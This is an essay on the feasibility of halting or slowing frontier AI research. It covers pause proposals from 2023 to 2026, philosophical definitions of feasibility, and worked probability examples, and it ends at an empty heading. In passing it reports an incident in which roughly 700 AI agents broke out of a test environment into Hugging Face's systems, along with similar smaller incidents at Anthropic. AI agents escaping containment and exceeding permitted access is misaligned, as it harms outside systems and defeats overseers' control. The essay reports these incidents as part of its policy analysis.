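# How Feasible Is It to Halt or Slow AI Research?

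## What halting or slowing AI research means, and who could do it

Proposals to halt or slow AI research would stop or delay the development of more capable AI. Their supporters mostly want time to learn how to control such systems, to write laws for them, or to decide whether anyone should build them. Few want to end all work on AI. The proposals usually cover frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Whether a halt or slowdown is feasible depends on who attempts it, because a city council, a chief executive and a president can each stop different things.

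### How companies build a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with research into better algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns. Researchers usually try these out on small models first. Then comes pretraining, the most expensive and time-consuming stage, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains. The model at this point is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A training program feeds it text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Over an enormous amount of text, the predictions improve and the model gains general abilities. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and work through long problems, which can make it much more capable. The company tests the result, often uses it internally, and finally sells access to it or publishes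 the weights for anyone to download.

Nearly all of this runs on specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure training compute, the computation used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, gave the magazine Nautilus an outsider's estimate that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. A finished model also needs chips for inference, the computation that produces each answer. If chips could do only inference, people could keep using existing models, but training new ones would be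 impractical.

Each stage offers something to stop, and at each stage something else would carry on.

| Stage | What someone could stop or delay | What would carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | The making of chips that can train models | Training on chips that already exist |
| Research | Funding, publication or particular lines of work on algorithms | Larger training runs with known methods |
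| Training | Runs above a set amount of compute | Smaller runs and better algorithms |
| Internal use | Use of a new model to help build its successor | Other uses, and research by people |
| Release | Sale of access, or publication of the weights | Everything inside the company |

Of these measures, a ban on release would probably slow research the least, because the developer could keep using the unreleased model in its own laboratory. A limit on training compute would slow research more, but it would become less effective as better algorithms made it possible to train a more capable model with the same compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own proposal, so they would also restrict some research on algorithms.

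### Halt, slowdown and pacing

A halt, or moratorium, stops a defined kind of AI research or training for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement for such a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and approves and monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval, and people could keep using existing models. Training DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute as the upper limit allows, so the limit is well below the present frontier. The halt would last until developers can safely build superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think this could take decades. In October 2026, Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and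 some two dozen co-authors instead proposed a fixed pause of about ten years, during which chipmakers would produce only inference chips.

A slowdown is any measure that delays advances in AI capabilities without stopping them. A modest example is Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Smaller experiments continue at the company and will make up part of the lost time.

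Pacing means tying the speed of development to progress in safety, through waiting periods or capability thresholds. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an early scheme in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei (2026) states in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting model training.

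A complete halt to AI research in one country may only slow it worldwide. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

### Why speed became the issue in 2026

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, with shrinking human involvement. A model writes code, proposes experiments and runs them. The company uses the results to train a better model, which then does the same work faster or better. Suppose one generation takes twelve months and each new generation takes half as long as the last. Four generations would then arrive in under two years (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months), three of them in the second year. This calculation leaves out real limits on speed. For example, a training run that occupies 100,000 chips for months does not finish early just because a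 model wrote its code. Still, the calculation shows why a waiting period is appealing, because ninety days would add only a quarter to a one-year cycle but would make a one-month cycle four times as long.

Insiders disagree about how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes his own company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). But he expects that AI could contribute to fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

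Public examples don't settle whether an AI model can design its successor. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits. The model proposed a design, received a score from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of the circuits beat published ones by a factor of ten or more. But designing a circuit that a program can score is a much narrower task than designing a successor, and the example shows the process working only where a quick and reliable score exists.

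Amodei's second reason for changing his mind is an incident in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but he worries that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned with what its makers wanted, could cause a catastrophe.

People who want a slowdown argue that safety work may need more time than this pace allows. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that developers write line by line, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can yet say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. Finding out takes experiments on models capable enough to be worth studying. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He now believes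 that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues have decades in mind, so a measure that would satisfy Amodei might be close to useless on their view of the problem.

### Calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories by the end of that month, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later passed 30,000. The institute said in its FAQ that the pause would cover only the largest training runs and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also cited the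 precedent of biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments over safety worries before the 1975 Asilomar conference.

The laboratories did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not halted their work because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. The letter was followed mostly by discussion, which may have been useful. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, but this assessment is generous and comes from the organisation that wrote the letter. The episode is rather narrow evidence about feasibility, because the signatories asked competing companies to stop voluntarily and had no means of making them do so. We can infer little from it about what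 would happen if a government ordered them to stop.

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025, with a shorter text and a more distant target. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, and it has since gathered more than 70,000 signatures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. It is still a halt under the definition above, with conditions for lifting it. The statement contains no compute limit or means of enforcement, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is partly an attempt to supply both.

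Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll that the institute released with the statement. In it, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark said that 95 percent do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll hardly supports that figure, because its finding that 5 percent favour the current unregulated development answers a different question.

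The calls of 2026 came largely from inside the industry, and by the end of the year the heads of two leading companies were appealing to the government, whereas campaigners in 2023 had appealed to the companies. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, though news reports called it a plea for a slowdown. In September Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among democracies, then coordination with China. In November he outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). That month Pachocki also suggested common capability limits for all developers, and OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips,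 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence on 2 December.

### Who could act, and what each controls

A researcher can choose which projects to work on, whom to work for and whether to speak out. One researcher acting alone has some influence, but not much. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote when commenting on the July statement that going slower would give the world much-needed time, but that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

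A campaign group has to work through other people because it has no chips or models of its own to switch off. It collects signatures, commissions polls and presses those who hold power.

The head of a frontier company can postpone a training run, hold back a release, or keep a new model out of the company's own research, but competitors can still continue. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, a cautious company could quickly lose its place.

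States and cities have power over land and building permits, which gives them power over new data centres. States can also pass laws that bind developers doing business there. Companies can respond by building elsewhere. Leakage is the part of a local slowdown that is offset when work moves to another place or company, or speeds up there.

A national government can do far more if the developers or their suppliers are in its jurisdiction. The AI Futures Project thinks that the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, and that this would take little time to set up. One company in the Netherlands makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and one in Germany makes the precision optics inside them, so Fithian argues that a handful of governments could cut off the supply of new chips. This would not affect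 the chips already in data centres. The US and Chinese governments matter most, and Nautilus reports that both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led jointly by the two countries could attract nearly every other state, using economic sanctions if some were reluctant. They estimate that without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. But neither country can decide for both, and Holliday and Fithian assume that each would stop only if it wanted a pause and could verify that the other had stopped too.

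## Feasibility for an agent: the probability that it happens if the agent tries

Since different people and institutions can stop different things, a definition of feasibility has to name an agent. For an agent A, which may be a person or an organisation, the feasibility of a measure is the probability that it goes into effect, given that A tries to bring it about:

feasibility for A = P(measure implemented | A tries)

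The vertical bar means "given that". A chief executive who decides to start a training run six weeks late will very probably get the delay, while a protester outside the building who wants the same delay has a far smaller chance.

In *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith illustrates the point with emigration from North Korea. Kim Jong-un could easily lift the restrictions on leaving the country, but Australia can hardly take in North Korean immigrants until he does. Both claims can be true because they concern different agents. She also warns against confusing the feasible with the likely. Kim could open the border, but it would be foolish to make plans that rely on it.

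The same is true of domestic legislation. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) compares the US president and members of Congress with a small group of volunteers who have day jobs, all of whom want better healthcare. A bill needs a majority in each house and the president's signature. The politicians can provide the votes and signature themselves, but the volunteers have to spend time and money persuading them. A federal law to slow AI would have to pass through the same steps, so a senator would likewise be better placed than a campaigner to get it passed.

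### Where the definition comes from

Public policy researchers were estimating feasibility long before philosophers tried to define it. In *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, written for the RAND Corporation, Dror (1969) gave three linked definitions of feasibility: an actor's ability to influence and implement policies, a probability distribution for each policy, and a range of policies that changes with time. Dror wanted forecasts that policymakers could use, and he proposed to get them with the Delphi method, which pools the judgments of a panel of experts over several rounds. His definitions already include both an agent and a probability. But he listed the main actors' intentions among the things that shape feasibility, so on his approach a policy becomes less feasible when the people in charge don't want it.

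Philosophers left the agent's own intentions out of the definition of feasibility because of the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) interprets "can" in this principle as "it is feasible". If feasibility were simply the probability that someone will do a thing, people could escape any duty by being determined not to carry it out. The philosopher David Estlund's example is dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy to do but which you will almost certainly never do. Similarly, a company head might be able to cancel a training run this afternoon but have no intention of doing so. Judged by probability alone, the cancellation would be infeasible, which is absurd.

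Defining feasibility as bare possibility is no better, because it counts too much as feasible. Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue* that no law of logic or nature prevents him from eradicating poverty single-handedly. Brennan and Southwood propose a definition between the two, on which a measure is feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried.

*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) turned this idea into two tests, which *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes verbatim. Under the binary test, an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome in a given context only if the action violates no hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature. Under the scalar test, one outcome is more feasible for one agent than a second outcome is for another agent if the first is more probable, given the soft constraints and given that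 each agent tries. Soft constraints, such as the economy, institutions, culture and other people's motives, make success less likely without ruling it out.

Lawford-Smith later wrote the scalar version as a formula, SF(O) = P(O | max A), where O is the outcome and max A is the best action open to the agent. The formula uses the best action because some attempts are hopeless. How feasible it is for someone to break a window depends on how likely it is to break if she throws a brick at it, not if she stares at it.

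The binary test rules out few ways of halting or slowing AI research. Even a permanent global halt passes, because no law of nature requires anyone to train a larger model. The test does exclude some measures for a time. Lawford-Smith counts the absolute limits of a budget or a workforce as hard constraints that may later disappear, and a treaty that relies on a monitoring device nobody has built would face a constraint of this kind. The scalar test distinguishes better between the measures that remain. It also removes the need for Brennan and Southwood's threshold of "reasonably likely", under which a measure with a 5 percent chance of success would presumably count as infeasible and drop out of the discussion. The scalar test gives that measure a feasibility of 0.05, and someone still has to decide whether the chance is worth taking.

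An estimate of feasibility needs a date because constraints change. Silva's example is same-sex marriage in the United States, which 12.6 percent of Americans supported in 1988 and 54.9 percent in 2014, a year before the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. Silva concludes that legalisation had low feasibility in the 1980s and high feasibility in the 2010s. The philosopher David Wiens has objected that an outcome we can reach later is feasible now, even if reaching it takes a long time. Dating the probabilities mostly resolves this disagreement, because "a halt by 2028" and "a halt by 2045" are different measures, and the same agent may have a very different chance of achieving each.

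### What the condition of trying leaves out

Hamlin finds the definition plausible but says that the idea of trying needs much more consideration. One difficulty is that the best action may be one that nobody could identify. Perhaps a certain sentence would persuade a president to support an AI treaty if an activist said it at the right moment. Any activist is physically able to say it, but it would be odd to conclude that a treaty is therefore highly feasible for activists. Silva discusses a similar example, in which an untrained person performs heart surgery and succeeds by luck, and argues that feasibility concerns intentional action, which takes knowledge and skill. So trying is best understood as a sustained effort to follow the most promising course of action that the agent can identify and carry out.

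Wiens (2014) raises a deeper objection in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*. He argues that assuming agents try ignores whatever keeps them from trying, and that some of these obstacles are real limits rather than bad excuses. When the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate, even decent people may be too afraid to act first. He suggests that international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars for this reason. He treats motivation as a resource, like money or technology, and argues that what we can achieve depends on our total stock of resources, including those we could obtain by investing or converting what we have.

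The objection fits AI well, since companies and governments usually cite fear of what a rival will do as their reason for not slowing down. Lawford-Smith answers that we should count everyone's motives except those of the agent whose options we are considering. If we are asking what the US government can achieve, the Chinese government's mistrust lowers the probability, but the US government's own mistrust doesn't. She leaves out the agent's reluctance because she doesn't want to let people "off the moral hook". Wiens replies that this assumes the concept of feasibility exists to mark the limits of our duties, which is an open question.

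I think Wiens is right about forecasting, but his point doesn't require a different definition. A forecaster needs one more number, the probability that the agent tries at all:

P(implemented) = P(A tries) × P(implemented | A tries) + P(A does not try) × P(implemented | A does not try)

It is useful to separate the probability that an agent tries from the probability that it succeeds if it tries, because either can make the overall probability low. If a government would probably succeed but is unlikely to try, campaigners should work on its motives. If it is eager to try but would probably fail, persuading it further is a waste of effort.

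Zofia Stemplowska, another critic, counts an action as feasible for an agent if some incentive could get the agent to try and the agent would then be likely to succeed, as Carey (2025) reports in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*. The incentive has to be conceivable, but nobody has to be in a position to offer it. She wants to distinguish people who are unwilling from people who are unable. Southwood describes an imaginary case in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot even attempt to rescue a drowning man. On the conditional definition, the rescue is feasible for him because he would succeed if he tried. Many people find this wrong. Stemplowska could say that the rescue is infeasible if no incentive would get him into the water.

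Few of the agents who might slow AI resemble Phelps. Stemplowska's account correctly classes a company as unwilling if it would suspend training for ten trillion dollars, but this doesn't help a campaigner if nobody will pay that much. Carey's more general criticism is that conceivable incentives matter when we assign blame, but someone planning a strategy needs to know which incentives are actually available. If a government might offer to compensate the company, we can treat the government as a separate agent and estimate what would happen if it made the offer.

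Southwood has since moved to a quite different view. *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* argues that feasibility claims fix which actions are worth deliberating about, but don't help us choose among those actions. If he is wondering whether to take up surfing again after an accident, his enjoyment of surfing is a reason to do it and the danger is a reason not to. Its feasibility is not a reason either way and only means that he has a decision to make.

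Carey accepts that feasibility claims sometimes serve this purpose but denies that it is their only one. People also rank proposals by their chances of success after deciding that all of them deserve discussion, as a campaign group does when it must choose between a federal bill and a state bill. For Southwood, the boundary depends on the facts, whatever people reasonably believe. If ten trapped miners are already dead, their rescue is not a fitting subject of deliberation, even for rescuers with good reason to think them alive. Nobody knows the corresponding facts about an AI agreement, so the boundary gives little guidance to anyone who has to decide now. Southwood's view is still a useful reminder that an estimate of what a campaign group can achieve has to start from something the group could decide to do, such as run a campaign, and not from something it could not, such as sign a treaty.

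### Whether a group, or humanity, can try

Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if its members have a way of making decisions together. A union of fruit pickers can try to clear a vineyard before the grapes go bad, but strangers who happen to live nearby cannot, even if there are enough of them, because nothing coordinates what they do. Companies, governments and treaty organisations are agents by this standard, but "the AI industry" and humanity are not.

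Defining "humanity tries" as "everyone tries" assumes away the disagreement that makes a global halt difficult. Its feasibility would then be close to 1, since every developer, chipmaker and government would be working for it. Assessing each individual's abilities separately doesn't work either. As Southwood notes in his survey, each member of a group may be able to do her part, but that doesn't settle whether the members can work together. For example, every head of a frontier company could stop that company's training runs, but it doesn't follow that any of them can bring about an industry-wide halt.

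The best reply is to name an agent that exists or could come to exist and, if it doesn't exist yet, to estimate separately the probability that it forms. The presidents of the United States and China form something like a joint agent once they have agreed on a text and on who does what. Before then they are two agents, each of whom can only try to get the other to negotiate. Even a single government may not act as one agent, since a president can seek a treaty that the Senate opposes, so naming the office is usually clearer.

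Some changes happen without any person or organisation bringing them about. Southwood's example is democracy in Equatorial Guinea, which might arise only through the gradual evolution of institutions. AI research might likewise slow down because investors lose interest or because larger models stop being much better. The probability of such a slowdown is worth forecasting, but it does not measure what anyone can achieve.

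### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of how the US or Chinese government would behave.

A campaign group wants the United States and China to agree to halt the training of more capable models. The measure counts as implemented if both countries sign by a set date and keep to the agreement for five years. The US government seeks such an agreement with probability 0.05 if the group campaigns and 0.04 if it doesn't. If the US government seeks the agreement, China accepts with probability 0.3. If both accept, the agreement holds for the five years with probability 0.5.

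For the group, feasibility is the product of the steps:

0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0075

This is a little under 1 percent. It would be a mistake to credit all of it to the group, because there was already some chance of an agreement without the campaign:

0.04 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.006

The difference an agent makes is the probability that the measure is implemented if the agent tries, minus the probability if the agent does not. For the group, this is 0.0075 − 0.006 = 0.0015, or about one chance in 667. Measuring the group's contribution by feasibility alone, 0.0075, would overstate it by a factor of five.

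A US president who seeks the agreement has already completed the step that the group was struggling to influence, so feasibility is the product of the remaining steps' probabilities, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If both leaders sign together, only compliance remains, and feasibility is 0.5.

| Agent | What trying consists of | Calculation | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | Campaigning for the US government to seek an agreement | 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.0075 |
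| US president | Seeking the agreement | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Both leaders | Signing together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agreement is the same in every row, but it is 20 times as feasible for the president as for the group, and more than 60 times as feasible for the two leaders together. Two people who agree on every number in the example might still disagree about the halt, with one calling it hopeless and the other giving it even odds, because they have different agents in mind.

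The results also depend on what counts as achieving the measure. If a signed agreement were enough, whether or not anyone complied, feasibility for the president would double to 0.3, and for both leaders signing together it would be 1. Lawford-Smith counts durability as part of the outcome, because when we ask whether a political arrangement is feasible, we usually mean for some length of time. Wiens disagrees, arguing that we can balance a spinning top on its point even though a nudge will knock it over. Lawford-Smith's usage is more helpful for a halt on AI research, since a halt that collapses after a month would do very little.

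### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is valid if each is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. But people tend to estimate the steps separately, as if they were independent.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a serious AI accident, which would alarm both governments. After an accident, the United States seeks an agreement with probability 0.32, and China would accept one with probability 0.75. Without an accident, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.25. The averages are still 0.05 and 0.3. But the United States mostly seeks an agreement when China is alarmed too, so the probability that China accepts, given that the United States has asked, is 0.57. The group's feasibility becomes 0.05 × 0.57 × 0.5, or about 0.014, nearly twice the original result. Estimating each step separately can therefore make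 a chain of events look much less likely than it is.

A president who resolved to seek the agreement whether or not an accident occurred would still face the average of 0.3, because the decision would no longer be evidence of an accident. Learning that someone is trying is different from asking what would happen if they tried. Lawford-Smith acknowledges in a footnote that decision theorists have found problems of this sort with conditional probabilities, and says she could switch to a counterfactual version if necessary. The counterfactual version is the right one for an agent deciding whether to act, because the agent needs to know what would happen if they tried, with the world otherwise as it is.

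The simple calculation also assumes that the group affects only the first step. If its campaign also improved the American offer, so that China's probability of accepting rose from 0.3 to 0.33, feasibility for the group would rise slightly, from 0.0075 to 0.00825, while the difference the group makes would rise by half, from 0.0015 to 0.00225. A campaign that made the offer look like a trick would lower both.

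Finally, the example contains only one route to an agreement. China might make the offer, or a group of smaller countries might draft a text that both powers could accept. A complete estimate would add the probabilities of all these routes without counting the same outcome twice. We also cannot use the same figures to estimate what the Chinese president could achieve, because the probability that Washington accepts a Chinese offer could be higher or lower than 0.3.

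The steps in such an estimate should match the events that really have to happen. Adding more steps to make the estimate seem rigorous lowers the result, since six steps with a probability of 0.7 each multiply to about 0.12. An author who also rounds each probability down a little for safety can turn a fair chance into a negligible one.

### Feasibility, desirability and high stakes

Lawford-Smith treats feasibility as independent of how desirable an outcome is, how risky it is to pursue, and how much effort it takes. People who disagree about whether a halt is desirable should therefore be able to agree on how feasible it is. Staging an opera may use up all of a man's time and money, but it is feasible for him if he has enough of both. Similarly, a president who would lose the next election over an AI treaty might still be able to conclude one. Losing the election is a reason against trying,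 but it doesn't make the treaty less feasible.

Whether an attempt is worth making depends more on how much it raises the probability of the measure than on feasibility. Its expected value is roughly that increase multiplied by the value of the measure, minus the resources the attempt takes and any harm it does. Lawford-Smith writes that an outcome with low feasibility can be worth pursuing if it would be very good, though one with zero feasibility never is. This is a sensible rule of thumb when the outcome would hardly ever come about without the agent, but it fails when the outcome is likely anyway. For example, if a law already has a 90 percent chance of passing, its passage is highly feasible for a group that campaigns for it, but the campaign may achieve nothing.

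The stakes with AI can be large enough to make tiny probabilities matter. If the agreement in the example would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 10 percentage points (again an invented number), the group's effort lowers it by 0.0015 × 0.1 = 0.00015. In a world of eight billion people, that is an expected 1.2 million lives saved. By that calculation, a measure that will almost certainly fail could be among the best things for the group to work on.

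I would not put much weight on the 1.2 million, because it rests on the difference between 0.05 and 0.04, which no poll or model could measure. If the campaign annoyed officials and lowered the probability to 0.03, the difference made would be −0.0015, and the same calculation would give 1.2 million lives lost. When success is unlikely and the stakes are enormous, knowing whether the effort helps or hurts is therefore more important than knowing exactly how much. Anyone who thinks a halt would itself be a disaster, for example because it would delay medical advances or entrench the governments that enforce it, has to treat its value as negative.

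Time and money spent on one measure can't be spent on others. Wiens makes this central to feasibility, because two outcomes that are each achievable alone may not be achievable together if they draw on the same limited resources. Silva replies that we can estimate the feasibility of one outcome at a time and consider competing uses of resources when we decide what to do. Silva remarks that nobody would call baking a chocolate cake on Sunday infeasible just because there isn't time to cook every other dish one likes.

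Silva's order of work seems simpler, but the comparison still has to happen at some point. If the group could instead raise the probability that a state law passes by 0.05, and the law would lower the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, the expected reduction would be 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025. That is more than the 0.00015 from the campaign for a treaty, although the treaty would reduce the risk twenty times as much if it were adopted.

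### How pessimism can make a measure infeasible

Unlike most estimates of probability, a forecast that nobody will cooperate can affect the outcome, because it can stop people from cooperating. Lawford-Smith describes a small-scale version. If I want to do something with others and strongly believe that you won't do your part, I will arrange things so that I don't need you. You then play no part, though you might have if I had asked.

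For example, suppose two countries can each pause or race. A country that races gets 3, whatever the other does. A country that pauses gets 4 if the other also pauses and 0 if it doesn't. If a country thinks the other will pause with probability q, pausing has an expected value of 4q, so it is the better choice only when q is above 0.75. Two countries that put q at 0.6 will both race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that its doubts were justified. If both put q at 0.8, they would pause, with no change in their interests or technology. Wiens's fearful but decent agents are in this position.

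Confidence does not help in every situation. If a country could get a payoff of 5 by racing while the other paused, it would do better to race whatever it believed, and an optimist who paused would lose. Which set of payoffs better describes the United States and China is a separate question. Confidence also cannot produce a monitoring device that nobody knows how to build.

Other people's pessimism lowers feasibility for an agent, but the agent's own pessimism doesn't, because this measure assumes that the agent tries. In the worked example, officials in Washington might become less willing to seek an agreement because they believe China would almost certainly refuse. If the probability that they seek one fell from 0.05 to 0.01 even with the group campaigning, feasibility for the group would fall from 0.0075 to 0.0015, although China's actual willingness would still be 0.3. Donors and volunteers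 can cause a similar drop by leaving a campaign that they expect to fail.

Carey warns that overly pessimistic predictions may steer us towards worse outcomes and that the path we take may then make better ones unreachable. Years of an AI race, for example, would leave the United States and China each with more chips, more capable models and more reason to distrust the other. Carey also warns against predictions that are too utopian, but a country that paused because it wrongly expected others to pause too would discover the mistake fairly soon. Excessive pessimism is harder to correct, because if Washington never makes an offer for fear of refusal, nobody learns how Beijing would have responded.

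## The case that a global halt is out of reach

Many people who want AI to advance more slowly still think a worldwide halt is impossible. In November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

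### The argument and its premises

The worry about authoritarian states creates a dilemma for a country that wants to halt AI research. If it stops alone, its rivals carry on and take the lead, so powerful AI arrives a little later and in worse hands. If its rivals agree to stop too, each country has to trust the others or check what they are doing, and so far the United States and China have neither the trust nor the means to check.

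The employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 accept much of this. They write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a common pace. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who are well placed to know how strong the pressure is but also have some interest in believing that they could not have stopped.

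A halt would also make cheating more rewarding. In an open race, a secret project is one competitor among many, but if everyone else has stopped, it can take the lead and keep it. A stricter agreement therefore needs better checks on compliance.

Amodei also argues that a global halt would be undesirable even if it were possible. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. On this view, a delay would harm people whose cures came too late. If careful developers can make the risks very small, a halt would cause that harm while adding little safety.

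| Premise | What it bears on | For whom it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever stops alone hands the lead to rivals | Desirability of a lone halt | A leading country, or a company among close competitors |
| A joint halt needs trust or checks that do not exist | Feasibility of a global halt | Any single government, and even more anyone who has to persuade one |
| AI will bring large benefits | Desirability of any halt | Everyone who would receive the benefits |
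| Developers can build AI safely | Desirability of any halt | Developers who take enough care |

Only the premise about trust and checks concerns feasibility. Halting alone is quite feasible for whoever would order it. Amodei's promise to stop if he lost confidence in safety makes sense only if Anthropic can stop, so his objection to stopping now is that it would be a bad idea. A halt that covers everyone may be out of reach for those who control only part of the industry. The US and Chinese presidents acting together would be much better placed to achieve one, since they could order the work on checks to begin.

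Amodei's change of mind suggests that the argument can rule out too much. In January 2026 he considered both slowing and stopping fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had ruled out doing very much in his January essay by saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless. By September Amodei wanted to slow down, convinced by faster self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident. Neither had anything to do with China's willingness to cooperate, but they made a slowdown more desirable, and he then found ways to attempt one.

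In his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz takes the China objection in the November essay to be about a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If it would, the main problem is the missing checks, which people can work on. If Amodei would still reject a halt, his case depends on the benefits of AI and on the claim that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds that the essay asserts this claim without arguing for it and doesn't explain how Anthropic would discover in time that it was wrong. Amodei acknowledges that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic. The claim therefore describes what developers could do if they were more careful, and their present record doesn't establish it.

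### Opponents of any slowdown

Some people who reject a halt also reject pacing. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and expects its economic and social effects to take decades. It argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies, and that such policies, if designed for superintelligence, would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. It recommends making society more resilient instead. This is an argument about whether a halt is desirable, and it would apply even if one were possible. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against the prediction that people will stay in control, though an accident that does little damage would also be expected from a normal technology.

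Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has told AI companies to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. President Trump dismissed the call for pacing, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that someone who really expects AI to threaten human survival should not run a company that builds it. The usual answer is that other companies would build it anyway, and less carefully.

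Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's September essay but added that research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk may be right that voluntary restraint is unlikely to slow research, but his alternative would restrict only releases and would not limit recursive self-improvement.

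### Amodei's three steps

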